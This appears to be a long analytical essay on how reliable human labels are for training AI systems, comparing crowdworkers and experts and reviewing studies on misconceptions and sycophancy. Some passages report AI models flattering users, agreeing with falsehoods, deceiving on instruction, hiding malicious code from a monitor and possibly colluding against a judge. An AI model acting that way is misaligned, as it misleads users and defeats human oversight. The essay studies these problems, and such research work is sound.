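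Han and colleagues describe a more general version of this ambiguity. Without an added restriction, their models can fit the same ratings whether the raters are mostly cooperative or adversarial with the true categories reversed. The researchers have to rule out the second possibility by assumption. This assumption is reasonable for a whole dataset but false for the items that most people get wrong.

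Weighting can still correct some misconceptions. If the people who know the truth about antibiotics also make fewer mistakes on other items, they will get more weight, and a large enough minority of them may outvote the majority.

### What agreement can't reveal

Agreement between labelers, a popular measure of quality because it doesn't require an answer key, ranks the two 80% pools in the wrong order. Two labelers agree 68% of the time when every item has a 20% error rate, and 79% of the time when a quarter of the items involve misconceptions. The second pool looks more reliable, although its majority votes are much less accurate.

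Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, has the same problem. If half the statements are true, kappa is 0.36 for the first pool and 0.57 for the second. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, 2026) found a weighted kappa of 0.50 for factual accuracy in ratings that OpenAI collected for news summaries. They warn that raters can be consistent and still inaccurate. Their method corrects for raters who are unusually strict or lenient, but it estimates strictness by comparing the raters with one another, so it would not detect leniency that all 15 raters shared.

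A unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a narrow majority, but weaker than it appears. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they erred independently, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden factors that determined their answers, all 14 were wrong about once in 67 questions.

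Asking the same person twice has a similar limit. It can catch slips, but someone who sincerely believes a myth will probably confirm it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that come from a difficult item, from a labeler's lasting tendencies and from a momentary lapse. The paper applies this approach to 500 language items that four people had labeled and then reviewed two months later. The part of its analysis that assumes one right answer per item counts a departure from the consensus label as an error. If all four people had shared a misconception about an item, this analysis would have recorded no errors on it.

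Detecting that a consensus is wrong takes more information than the votes alone, and sometimes the voters can supply it. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally sure. So they also asked people to predict how others would vote, and chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who knew about Harrisburg expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than the average prediction, and the method chose the right answer.

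Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions answered by Mechanical Turk workers, whose predictions were mostly close to an even split. Prelec and colleagues note that the method is limited by what the respondents know. It can find a well-informed minority that a vote would ignore, but it helps little on questions where no such minority exists.

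The other source of information is an outside answer key. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. For the two 80% pools, an expert who checked 100 five-labeler majority votes from each would expect to find about six errors in one pool and 17 in the other. No amount of agreement data would have revealed this difference. The check is easy while someone knows the answers, but when no one does, it becomes unavailable, as do specialist labels.

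### Level and slope: an illustration

A simple model shows how different remedies might fare as AI becomes more capable. The numbers in it are invented, and its purpose is only to illustrate the argument. Let s be a labeler's skill and d the difficulty of judging an item:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − d)))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and Han and colleagues also use it as a building block. A labeler whose skill equals the difficulty is right half the time. Suppose that the difficulty, d, equals the AI model's capability, m. Unaided crowdworkers have a skill of 2 and specialists a skill of 4. Crowdworkers with an AI assistant that improves along with the model have a skill of 1 + 0.9m.

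| Model capability | Crowdworkers | Specialists | Aided crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 66.8% |
| m = 5 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 62.2% |
| m = 10 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 50.0% |

At m = 3 specialists are the best choice, and a developer who compared the options only at that point would conclude that hiring specialists works better than assisting crowdworkers. By m = 5, specialists are only as accurate as unaided crowdworkers were two steps earlier. Hiring specialists raises the starting accuracy, but accuracy then falls just as steeply as it does for unaided crowdworkers. Assistance slows the decline because aided crowdworkers fall behind the model only a tenth as fast, but beyond m = 10 they too are wrong more often than right. Accuracy would hold steady only if labelers' skill rose by at least as much as the model's capability.

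The two remedies could also strengthen each other. If specialists' two extra points of skill add to the benefit of the same assistant, their accuracy reaches 50% at m = 30 instead of m = 10. Without assistance, the same two points raise that point only from m = 2 to m = 4. Experiments are needed to test whether expertise and assistance add up like this.

Accuracies near zero describe labelers who are misled into choosing the wrong answer, for example by a misconception. Labelers who don't know the answer can guess, and will be right half the time when there are two answers. If everyone who fails to recognize the right answer guesses, accuracy at m = 10 becomes 50.0% for crowdworkers, 50.1% for specialists and 75% for aided crowdworkers. Whether voting helps depends on whether labelers are misled or guessing. A majority vote of five misled, unaided crowdworkers at m = 3 would be right only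 about 12% of the time, whereas voting among labelers who guess would at worst be useless.

The model leaves out that real items vary in difficulty and that an answer can be hard to produce but easy to check, as in the earlier superconductor example. It also uses a single number for skill, which can't represent a labeler's skill in both medicine and law. Its most important assumption is that the assistance is honest. The 0.9 stands for an assistant that uses nearly all of its growing ability to help the labeler see the truth. If the assistant shares the labeler's misconception, that number could be zero. If it argues for whichever answer the labeler will accept, the number could be negative, and a more capable assistant would make the labels worse.

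### Measured levels and slopes

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar in games between AI models, where a "Guard" tries to supervise a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. They plotted these ratings against the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, which they used as a measure of general ability. The height of each line corresponds to the level in the illustration, and its steepness to the slope.

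The slopes differed widely between games. In one, the Houdini hid a malicious change in a computer program and the Guard looked for it. Guards started with an advantage, but Houdinis gained more from greater ability. This was mainly because stronger models more often produced a change that worked, not because their working changes were harder to detect. Debate looked more favorable to oversight. Two Houdinis argued opposite sides of a question from TruthfulQA, and a Guard judged who was right. Stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful against them.

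This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the 0.9. The judges were AI models, and they improved because the researchers substituted stronger ones, which a developer can't do with people. The debates also used a fixed set of 20 TruthfulQA questions, while in the illustration the questions get harder as the model improves. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no reading questions, the lines for judges and debaters were both mostly flat. Engels and colleagues add that their setup assumes the two debaters oppose each other, and that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

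They also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's and intermediate models could supervise one another in a chain. Debate had the highest success rate, 51.7%, against 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games. But a judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right 50% of the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins, so most of Debate's lead at that gap comes from guessing.

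The researchers also expected slopes to change. They describe skill at a task as flat below some minimum of general ability, then rising, then flat again when no further improvement is possible, and they found this pattern in a simple counting game. A slope measured over a modest range of models may therefore not hold beyond that range. The study ran from February to April 2025, and its most capable model was a version of GPT-4o, far below the best models of late 2026.

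## Comparisons of crowdworkers, educated lay people and experts on factual questions

The specialists' lead over crowdworkers in that illustration was invented. Researchers who compared real groups found gaps ranging from almost nothing to 31 percentage points, partly because they define "expert" differently. Some require a doctorate in the subject, while others accept any graduate student, although a graduate student in history may know no more about antibiotics than a crowdworker.

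### Errors in AI-written answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers, so they knew which ones were wrong. They had GPT-4 answer 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, in twelve ways each. Some answers were correct. Others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, and two further kinds were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress.

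The crowd was 377 American workers from Mechanical Turk, who compared 5,280 pairs of answers. All had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%, and the interface made them wait 20 seconds before choosing. The "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they weren't specialists in health or any other subject the questions covered. They judged 200 of the pairs and spent about two minutes on each.

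Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings. An answer rated g points above another is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)) of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Crowdworkers' choices gave long correct answers a rating of 1,091 and long answers with several major errors 1,025, so a correct answer would be expected to win about 59% of the time. The master's graduates' choices gave ratings of 1,162 and 892, which raises that figure to about 83%. Crowdworkers also rated the answers with major errors slightly above correct answers with grammar mistakes (1,025 against 1,015), while the graduates rated them far below (892 against 1,108).

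Crowdworkers may have noticed the errors but cared more about other things. To check, Wu and Aji had labelers judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Crowdworkers' accuracy ratings came out at 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors, which means they were almost equally likely to judge either kind more accurate.

The graduates also made mistakes. Their overall ratings were nearly the same for long answers with about three minor errors (1,024) and short answers with none (1,029). These ratings are also less certain because they are based on only 200 comparisons, so each of the 66 possible pairings of answer types came up about three times.

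The crowdworkers probably did poorly because they read too quickly. A shared misconception is an unlikely reason, since few people can believe that ten cups of coffee a day relieve stress. If haste was the cause, the graduates did better more because they were careful than because they knew more, and a developer might get some of the same improvement by paying crowdworkers to slow down.

But care doesn't explain everything. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied errors that models made on their own in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, marked whether each of 1,500 responses contained various kinds of error. For comparison, the researchers labeled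 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the response sounded assertive. They also misjudged cautious responses, reporting more factual errors in them than in ordinary responses, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

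The crowdworkers seem to have been paying attention. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different question, and crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. People can spot an off-topic answer just by reading it, but they have to know or check the facts to spot a false one. When they did neither, they apparently judged by tone. A confident tone sways many labelers in the same direction, so adding more votes doesn't remove the resulting errors. The size of the effect is less certain because the researchers who designed the experiment also supplied the comparison labels, which they describe as useful but not strictly unbiased.

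Crowdworkers can also report errors that aren't there. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, recruited 124 people through Prolific to mark mistakes in short AI-written hotel highlights. Subject knowledge would have helped very little, because workers were given the hotel's description, which contained everything they needed. Only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which was a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. In-house experts then reviewed 60 passages that crowdworkers had marked and found no error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description marked it as wrong.

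### Users and experts on Chatbot Arena

Voters on Chatbot Arena ask their own questions. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, expects most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, so they probably know more about AI than an ordinary crowdworker. To check the votes' quality, its researchers sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5. Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers blind. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

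In the Llama comparisons, users agreed with the two experts 72.8% and 77.8% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time. In the GPT-3.5 comparisons, the figures were 73.8% and 83.1% for users and 79.4% between the experts, so one expert agreed with the users more often than with the other expert. The paper attributes most of the disagreement between experts to questions without a right answer, and most of the remaining gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

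*Chatbot Arena* concludes that the votes are of decent quality, but the agreement rates overstate their quality. GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons with Llama, taking 81.2% of the users' votes and 89.4% of one expert's. Two people who favored it at those rates but otherwise chose at random would agree about 75% of the time if neither recorded ties. The users and this expert agreed 72.8% of the time. Both knew which model was generally better, but they showed no sign of agreeing on which answers were exceptions. In the other three comparisons between users and experts, agreement was 5 to 12 points above the level expected by chance.

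Calling the labelers in these studies "experts" also overstates their expertise. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes its 58 labelers as "expert-level" and more skilled than average crowdworkers because most were graduate students. They may well have been more careful, but visitors to Chatbot Arena ask about subjects ranging from poetry to medicine, and no graduate student specializes in all of them.

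In 2026 Arena, as the site is now called, began to check facts separately, on the grounds that manual checking is slow and votes may not always reflect such checks. Its search agents examined more than two million claims from real conversations and rated 87% of those in ordinary chats as true. Across models, factual accuracy scores correlated only weakly with scores from users' votes. Voters may still be able to recognize false claims, since a model that says very little can be perfectly accurate and still lose, and a long answer with some false claims can win because of its true ones.

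### Half an hour with a search engine

Giving crowdworkers more time and internet access may not be enough to close the gap with experts. GPQA, a science test that Rein and colleagues designed to be "Google-proof", has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

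Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the non-experts found the answer to about 12% of the questions and the experts to about 53%. Excluding questions that the experts later identified as flawed raises their raw score to 74%, which still leaves them wrong on about a quarter.

This is the clearest evidence that subject knowledge can matter more than effort. It doesn't estimate the usual gap between experts and non-experts, because GPQA was designed to have questions that a search wouldn't answer. This caveat applies even more to GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that developers often use to test new models. A question qualified only if both expert checkers got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong, so the selection guarantees a large gap.

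GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions when the test came out, and later models have done much better. Most of the non-experts got each of these questions wrong. If a developer had asked similar people to judge a model's answers, the labelers would therefore have been less accurate on the questions than the model.

### Lay people as fact-checkers

Most claims in the news don't require a PhD to assess, and groups of lay people have done much better on them. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected for fact-checking, often because it predicted that they were misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article online, with up to 30 minutes per article in their trial task. 1,128 workers from Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and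 opening sentence, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half of the workers also saw the publisher's web domain.

All three professionals put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49.3% of the time, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups of lay people. When the lay people could see each article's publisher, the ratings from groups of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the average professional rating, which was not significantly below the 0.62 among professionals. Groups of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly above it.

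On a like-for-like comparison, the crowd of 22 lay people probably came close to a single professional fact-checker without surpassing one. The researchers compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared the fact-checkers with one another individually. Averaging partly cancels out individual raters' quirks, which makes the average easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker had agreed with each of the other three as well as they agreed with one another, that person's correlation with their average would have been about 0.72.

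The crowd still did well for 36 seconds of reading. When one article had been called true by most fact-checkers and another had not, the average rating from a group of 26 was higher for the first 86% of the time. Ten raters cost about 90 cents per article. Individual raters often got articles wrong, so the accuracy came from averaging, which suggests that many of their errors were independent.

Raters who knew more about politics, or who did better on a test of analytical thinking, agreed more with the fact-checkers. But groups of 26 made up only of these raters did not do significantly better than ordinary balanced groups. Selection did roughly halve the number of raters needed to match the professionals' agreement with one another. A developer in this position could therefore use either better-informed labelers or more labelers and get much the same labels.

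*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) came to a less favorable conclusion. The researchers sent each of 135 popular news stories to fact-checkers from major news outlets and to about 90 American adults, collecting 12,883 lay judgments. They took the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the truth, and used as a benchmark how often one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others. This benchmark was 72.8%, according to *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), an article by two of the researchers. The most common answer in groups of ordinary respondents matched the fact-checkers' verdict less than 63% of the time. Groups with high political knowledge reached 64%. More complex machine-learning methods for combining the responses reached 68% at best, on stories for which the benchmark was 69.4%.

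Sanderson and Tucker identify three main differences from the study by Allen and colleagues:

- **Sources.** Their stories all came from outlets known for publishing false news. Facebook's selection also included mainstream outlets, and in preliminary work they had found that people judge mainstream stories significantly better.
- **Age of the stories.** Respondents judged each story within 72 hours of publication, often before any fact-checker or news outlet had looked into it. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, and their accuracy was already well established.
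- **Amount of text.** Respondents received the whole article rather than the headline and opening sentence, which the researchers say also affects people's judgments.

No one has tested how much each difference contributed. The age of the stories matters most for labeling the outputs of AI models. People rating a year-old story may remember that it turned out to be false, and a crowd is good at pooling such memories, but it has little to pool when a claim is new. A labeler checking a common health myth is in the position of Allen and colleagues' raters, while one checking a model's original argument is closer to the raters in the other study.

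The favorable result seems to have been more influential. A 2025 study, *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, says that even fairly small groups of non-experts can be about as accurate as experts. Social media companies have also adopted the idea. X launched what it now calls Community Notes in 2021, and *Trust the crowd*, a 2026 study of whether such notes persuade readers, lists later schemes at YouTube, Meta and TikTok. However, neither 2021 experiment tested the procedure used in Community Notes. There, users choose which posts to check and write an explanation, which appears only if a varied group of other users finds it helpful.

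### Degrees, courses and myths about the brain

*Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) measured misconceptions directly by asking Americans whether statements about the brain were true, whereas news stories and planted errors give only indirect evidence. Seven of the statements were well-known myths, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. The survey ran on a public research website and compared 598 educators, 234 people who had taken many college courses on the brain and 3,045 others. The researchers call the last group the general public, but everyone in it had attended college and 63% had a degree.

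On average, the general public believed 68% of the myths, the educators 56% and the people with neuroscience training 46%. The advantage of training depended heavily on the myth:

| Myth | General public | Educators | Neuroscience training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn better in their preferred learning style | 93% | 76% | 78% |
| Seeing letters backwards is a common sign of dyslexia | 76% | 59% | 50% |
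| Being "left-brained" or "right-brained" helps explain how people learn | 64% | 49% | 32% |
| We use only 10% of our brain | 36% | 33% | 14% |

Neuroscience training helped people most on myths that a neuroscience course would probably cover. People with this training did no better than the educators on learning styles, a topic that belongs more to education than to neuroscience, and most people in both groups were wrong about it.

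These percentages determine whether a majority vote would help. Suppose a developer asks five randomly chosen people whether some of us are left-brained and others right-brained. If they came from the general public, the majority would mark this myth true about 75% of the time, compared with about 19% if they came from the group with neuroscience training. Hiring specialists would therefore correct this label in most cases. But on the claim about learning styles, a majority from the group with neuroscience training would still be wrong about 93% of the time.

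Macdonald and colleagues also estimated the separate effects of education and subject knowledge. People with a graduate degree believed 0.6 fewer of the seven myths than people with only a college degree. People who had finished college did not differ significantly from those who had attended only some. Taking many neuroscience courses was associated with believing 1.0 fewer myths than taking none, while taking one or a few had no clear effect. Reading peer-reviewed journals was associated with believing 0.6 fewer. Even if all three effects add up, they would account for only 2.2 myths, and respondents believed 4.5 on average.

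General education thus seems to protect modestly against misconceptions, and studying the subject in depth seems to protect somewhat more. The survey can't show how much college itself helps, because the researchers left out the few respondents who had never attended. It also can't show that the courses changed anyone's mind, since people who doubt popular claims may be more likely to take such courses. In a later experiment, *Effect of a Science of Learning Course on Beliefs in Neuromyths*, a course on learning reduced belief in such myths only modestly, with belief in the left-brain and right-brain myth falling by 3%.

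The review *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* found that working teachers who know more true facts about the brain also tend to believe more myths about it. Among trainee teachers, those who know more usually believe fewer myths. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that teachers who read about the brain may come across more misinformation, or that teachers who already believe the myths may be more eager to read about the brain. Either way, a quiz on basic facts could be a poor way to choose labelers, because someone might pass it easily and still mark the most popular myths as true.

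### The dispute over a "superhuman" fact-checker

The choice of comparison group became a subject of public argument in March 2024, when researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, an AI system that splits a long answer into individual factual claims, searches Google for each one and decides whether the results support it. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact-checking*, the researchers ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that people had already labeled. It agreed with the human labelers on 72% of them. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It cost about a twentieth as much as the human labelers. The researchers wrote that AI agents could achieve "superhuman rating performance".

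Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, replied that "superhuman" might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He compared the label to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that a claim of superhuman performance would require a comparison with expert fact-checkers and details of the human labelers' qualifications, pay and methods.

The results support a narrower claim, that SAFE was more accurate than these particular labelers. If the 100 disagreements were typical, the labelers were right on at most 79% of the claims and SAFE on at most 93%. Both figures assume that every verdict they shared was correct, which is unlikely, but errors in those verdicts would lower both figures equally. SAFE would still be at least 14 points more accurate, which would give a developer choosing between the two good reason to prefer it. But professional fact-checkers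 might also have beaten these labelers by 14 points, so the result doesn't show that SAFE was better than people in general.

Another reason not to use crowdworkers as the yardstick for AI judges is that the two may share weaknesses. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judges on 20 collections of ratings, covering tasks such as translation and dialogue. Where people had rated items on a scale, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The researchers tentatively suggest that models and non-experts both respond to surface features, while experts apply stricter standards. If that is right, testing an AI judge against crowdworkers can hide its weaknesses.

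Marcus objected to the evidence for SAFE, and AI fact-checking has advanced since then. Arena now states that models are increasingly better than humans at checking facts. It adjusts its search agents' estimates using a set of verified answers, so it doesn't treat crowdworkers' labels as the truth.

### What differs besides knowledge

The groups in these studies differed in several ways at once:

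| Study | Groups | Task | Time and tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | 377 crowdworkers; 20 people with master's degrees | Compare answers with planted errors (5,280 and 200 pairs) | Crowd: at least 20 seconds. Graduates: about 2 minutes | Long correct answer expected to beat one with major errors 59% (crowd) or 83% (graduates) of the time |
| Hosking and colleagues | Prolific crowdworkers; the researchers | Mark errors in 1,500 responses (researchers: 300 per error type) | Researchers labeled "carefully" | Crowd reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive responses |
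| Schmidtová and colleagues | 124 crowdworkers; in-house experts | Mark errors in 496 hotel highlights (experts: 60 marked passages) | Hotel description supplied | 32 of 60 marked passages had no error |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Site users; graduate students | Choose the better answer (160 comparisons for each pair of models) | Students: 3–5 minutes with web search | Users agreed with students 73–83% of the time; students agreed with each other 79–90% |
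| GPQA, from *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* | Skilled non-experts; experts with or pursuing PhDs | 448 science questions | Non-experts: over 30 minutes with web access | 34% and 65% correct |
| Allen and colleagues | 1,128 crowdworkers; 3 fact-checkers | Rate 207 news articles | Crowd: 36 seconds, headline and opening. Fact-checkers: online research | Groups of 22 correlated at 0.66 with average fact-checker; fact-checkers at 0.62 with each other |
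| Godel and colleagues | About 90 adults per story; fact-checkers | Judge 135 news stories | Full article, within 72 hours of publication | Simple votes under 63% for ordinary crowds; fact-checker benchmark 72.8% |
| Macdonald and colleagues | 3,045 members of the public; 598 educators; 234 people with neuroscience training | Judge 7 myths | No looking up answers | Believed 68%, 56% and 46% of the myths |
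| SAFE, from VentureBeat | Human labelers; AI system | Check about 16,000 claims | SAFE: Google Search | Agreed on 72%; SAFE right in 76 of 100 disagreements |

These groups overlap in education. About 66% of Allen and colleagues' crowdworkers had at least a bachelor's degree, which supports Habryka's remark, in the argument about WebGPT, that most Mechanical Turk workers have one. Some of Wu and Aji's crowdworkers may also have had a master's degree, the only qualification the study required of its experts.

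The experts usually had more time and better tools. The Berkeley students on Chatbot Arena had instructions to look things up, while visitors to the site could vote on a first impression, so part of the students' advantage may have come from using a search engine. The professionals in the study by Allen and colleagues had an even greater advantage in time and tools, which makes it more impressive that the crowd came close.

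Screening also differed. Allen and colleagues chose their fact-checkers after extensive vetting, gave them a trial task and discussed the results with them. Crowdworkers typically qualify through a high approval rate on earlier jobs, which is a weak filter. Everyone in the hotel study had an approval rate above 90%, yet three quarters failed the attention checks. Better pay didn't solve that problem. Schmidtová and colleagues paid £8 an hour and added £4.60 for workers who passed, which brought them up to the UK living wage. But no study in the table varied pay alone, so its effect is unknown.

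The experts often also supplied the answers used for grading. Godel and colleagues counted a story as false if that was the fact-checkers' most common verdict, and Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' labels with labels they had made themselves. With this method, an error that all the experts share counts as correct. Only the planted errors, the brain myths and GPQA had answers fixed in advance. Specialists wrote GPQA's answers, and other specialists later found some of the questions flawed.

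A better experiment would give crowdworkers, graduates from unrelated fields and specialists the same screening and pay, vary the time and tools within each group, and use questions with independently established answers. If the graduates still outperformed the crowdworkers, the difference would come from general education or ability, and any further lead by the specialists would come mostly from knowing the subject.

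## Do raters prefer convincing falsehoods to corrections?

In several of these comparisons, people judged whether something was true, but preference labels can also reflect how a reply treats the user. If a user writes "I think antibiotics will clear up my cold", an accurate reply has to contradict them, while a false one can agree warmly.

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with users who are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behavior in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Those assistants are long out of date, but the researchers also tested directly whether labelers reward agreement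 with a misconception.

### An experiment with 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues took about 75 misconceptions from TruthfulQA and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast on health and diet myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them with web searches and GPT-4's help. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to "true" when asked whether each claim was true. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claims that the sun looks yellow from space and that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true.

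In each test a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", which they wrote themselves
- an explained correction, in which a model spent a paragraph refuting the claim
- a paragraph agreeing with the claim, from the same model under instructions to deceive people subtly

The researchers wanted to imitate a very capable model that tells people what they want to hear. To make the agreeing replies more convincing, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The paper describes no such selection for the explained corrections, so the comparison probably favored the agreeing replies.

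Crowdworkers then compared the agreeing reply with the explained correction. Five people judged each pair, for 1,330 judgments in total. They had passed two rounds of screening but received minimal instructions. They saw the user's message and the two replies, and chose the better one. They could not look anything up, which imitates sandwiching. The researchers expected the crowdworkers' feedback to be more reliable because they weren't the user who held the belief.

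People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. We can't tell from the experiment why some chose the false reply. They may have believed the myth already, or the reply may have persuaded them. Some may have doubted it but still thought it was better written, since nobody asked them which reply was true.

### What the reward model had learned

The reward model behind Claude 2 was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. It scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but at the hardest level the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Each level has only about 33 misconceptions, so 45% is about 15 of them, and another set of equally hard ones could easily have given 30% or 60%.

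The 95% figure probably has more to do with explanation than with truth. The response "I don't think that's right" explained nothing to the user, while the competing response was a polished paragraph. People made similar choices in one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), where 80 participants completed five surveys each and favored a falsehood over an uninformative truth in 68.25% of the 400 responses. A developer can avoid this problem without hiring anyone by showing labelers corrections that include explanations.

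Sharma and colleagues also tested how well the reward model could pick out a truthful reply from many. They used best-of-N sampling, which has a model write N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. They told a version of Claude 1.3 to deceive the user and had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception. Some of these refuted the misconception anyway. The researchers compared the reward model with a hypothetical ideal judge that always picks a truthful reply if there is one.

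On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, against about 25% for the ideal judge. The ideal judge fails only when all 4,096 replies are sycophantic, so a truthful reply was available for about 75% of these misconceptions. The reward model failed to select one in roughly two thirds of those cases.

The replies came from a model instructed to deceive, so this doesn't mean that Claude 2 would have agreed with 75% of hard misconceptions. Across all the misconceptions, choosing replies by the reward model's score did reduce sycophancy. It worked somewhat better when the researchers began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for factual accuracy regardless of their own beliefs. This required no new labels, so the reward model must already have contained some useful information that its ordinary scores did not reflect.

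The experiment's difficulty scale is a weak point. The myths that we use 10% of our brains and that people learn better in their preferred learning style are both at level three, but the general public was far more likely to believe the second in the survey by Macdonald and colleagues. So Claude 2's probabilities are a rough guide to what people believe, although people's choices did get worse as the level rose.

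A model should also give a higher probability to claims that are partly true, so the hardest level may include claims wrongly marked as false. Two of its claims are that learning music helps boost your thinking and that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss, and informed people might disagree about both. The researchers warn that some of their misconceptions may be factual. They call the dataset a proof of concept and recommend a larger one with more thorough fact-checking.

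The experiment also had no expert group. The results support the paper's call for methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings", but a developer could do that by hiring experts. A dietitian would probably have recognized many of the diet myths. To find out whether feedback needs a scalable improvement, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with specialists and with falsehoods that specialists find hard to recognize.

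### What ordinary preference labels reward

Developers don't usually train models on paragraphs written to deceive, so Sharma and colleagues also examined what labelers favor in more typical data. They used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset Anthropic released in 2022. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted the labeler's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and labelers also favored truthful answers.

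But users are often right, and an accurate answer should then agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They examined HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators come from five countries. An AI grader judged how valid each claim was and placed each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

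| Dataset | Labelers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

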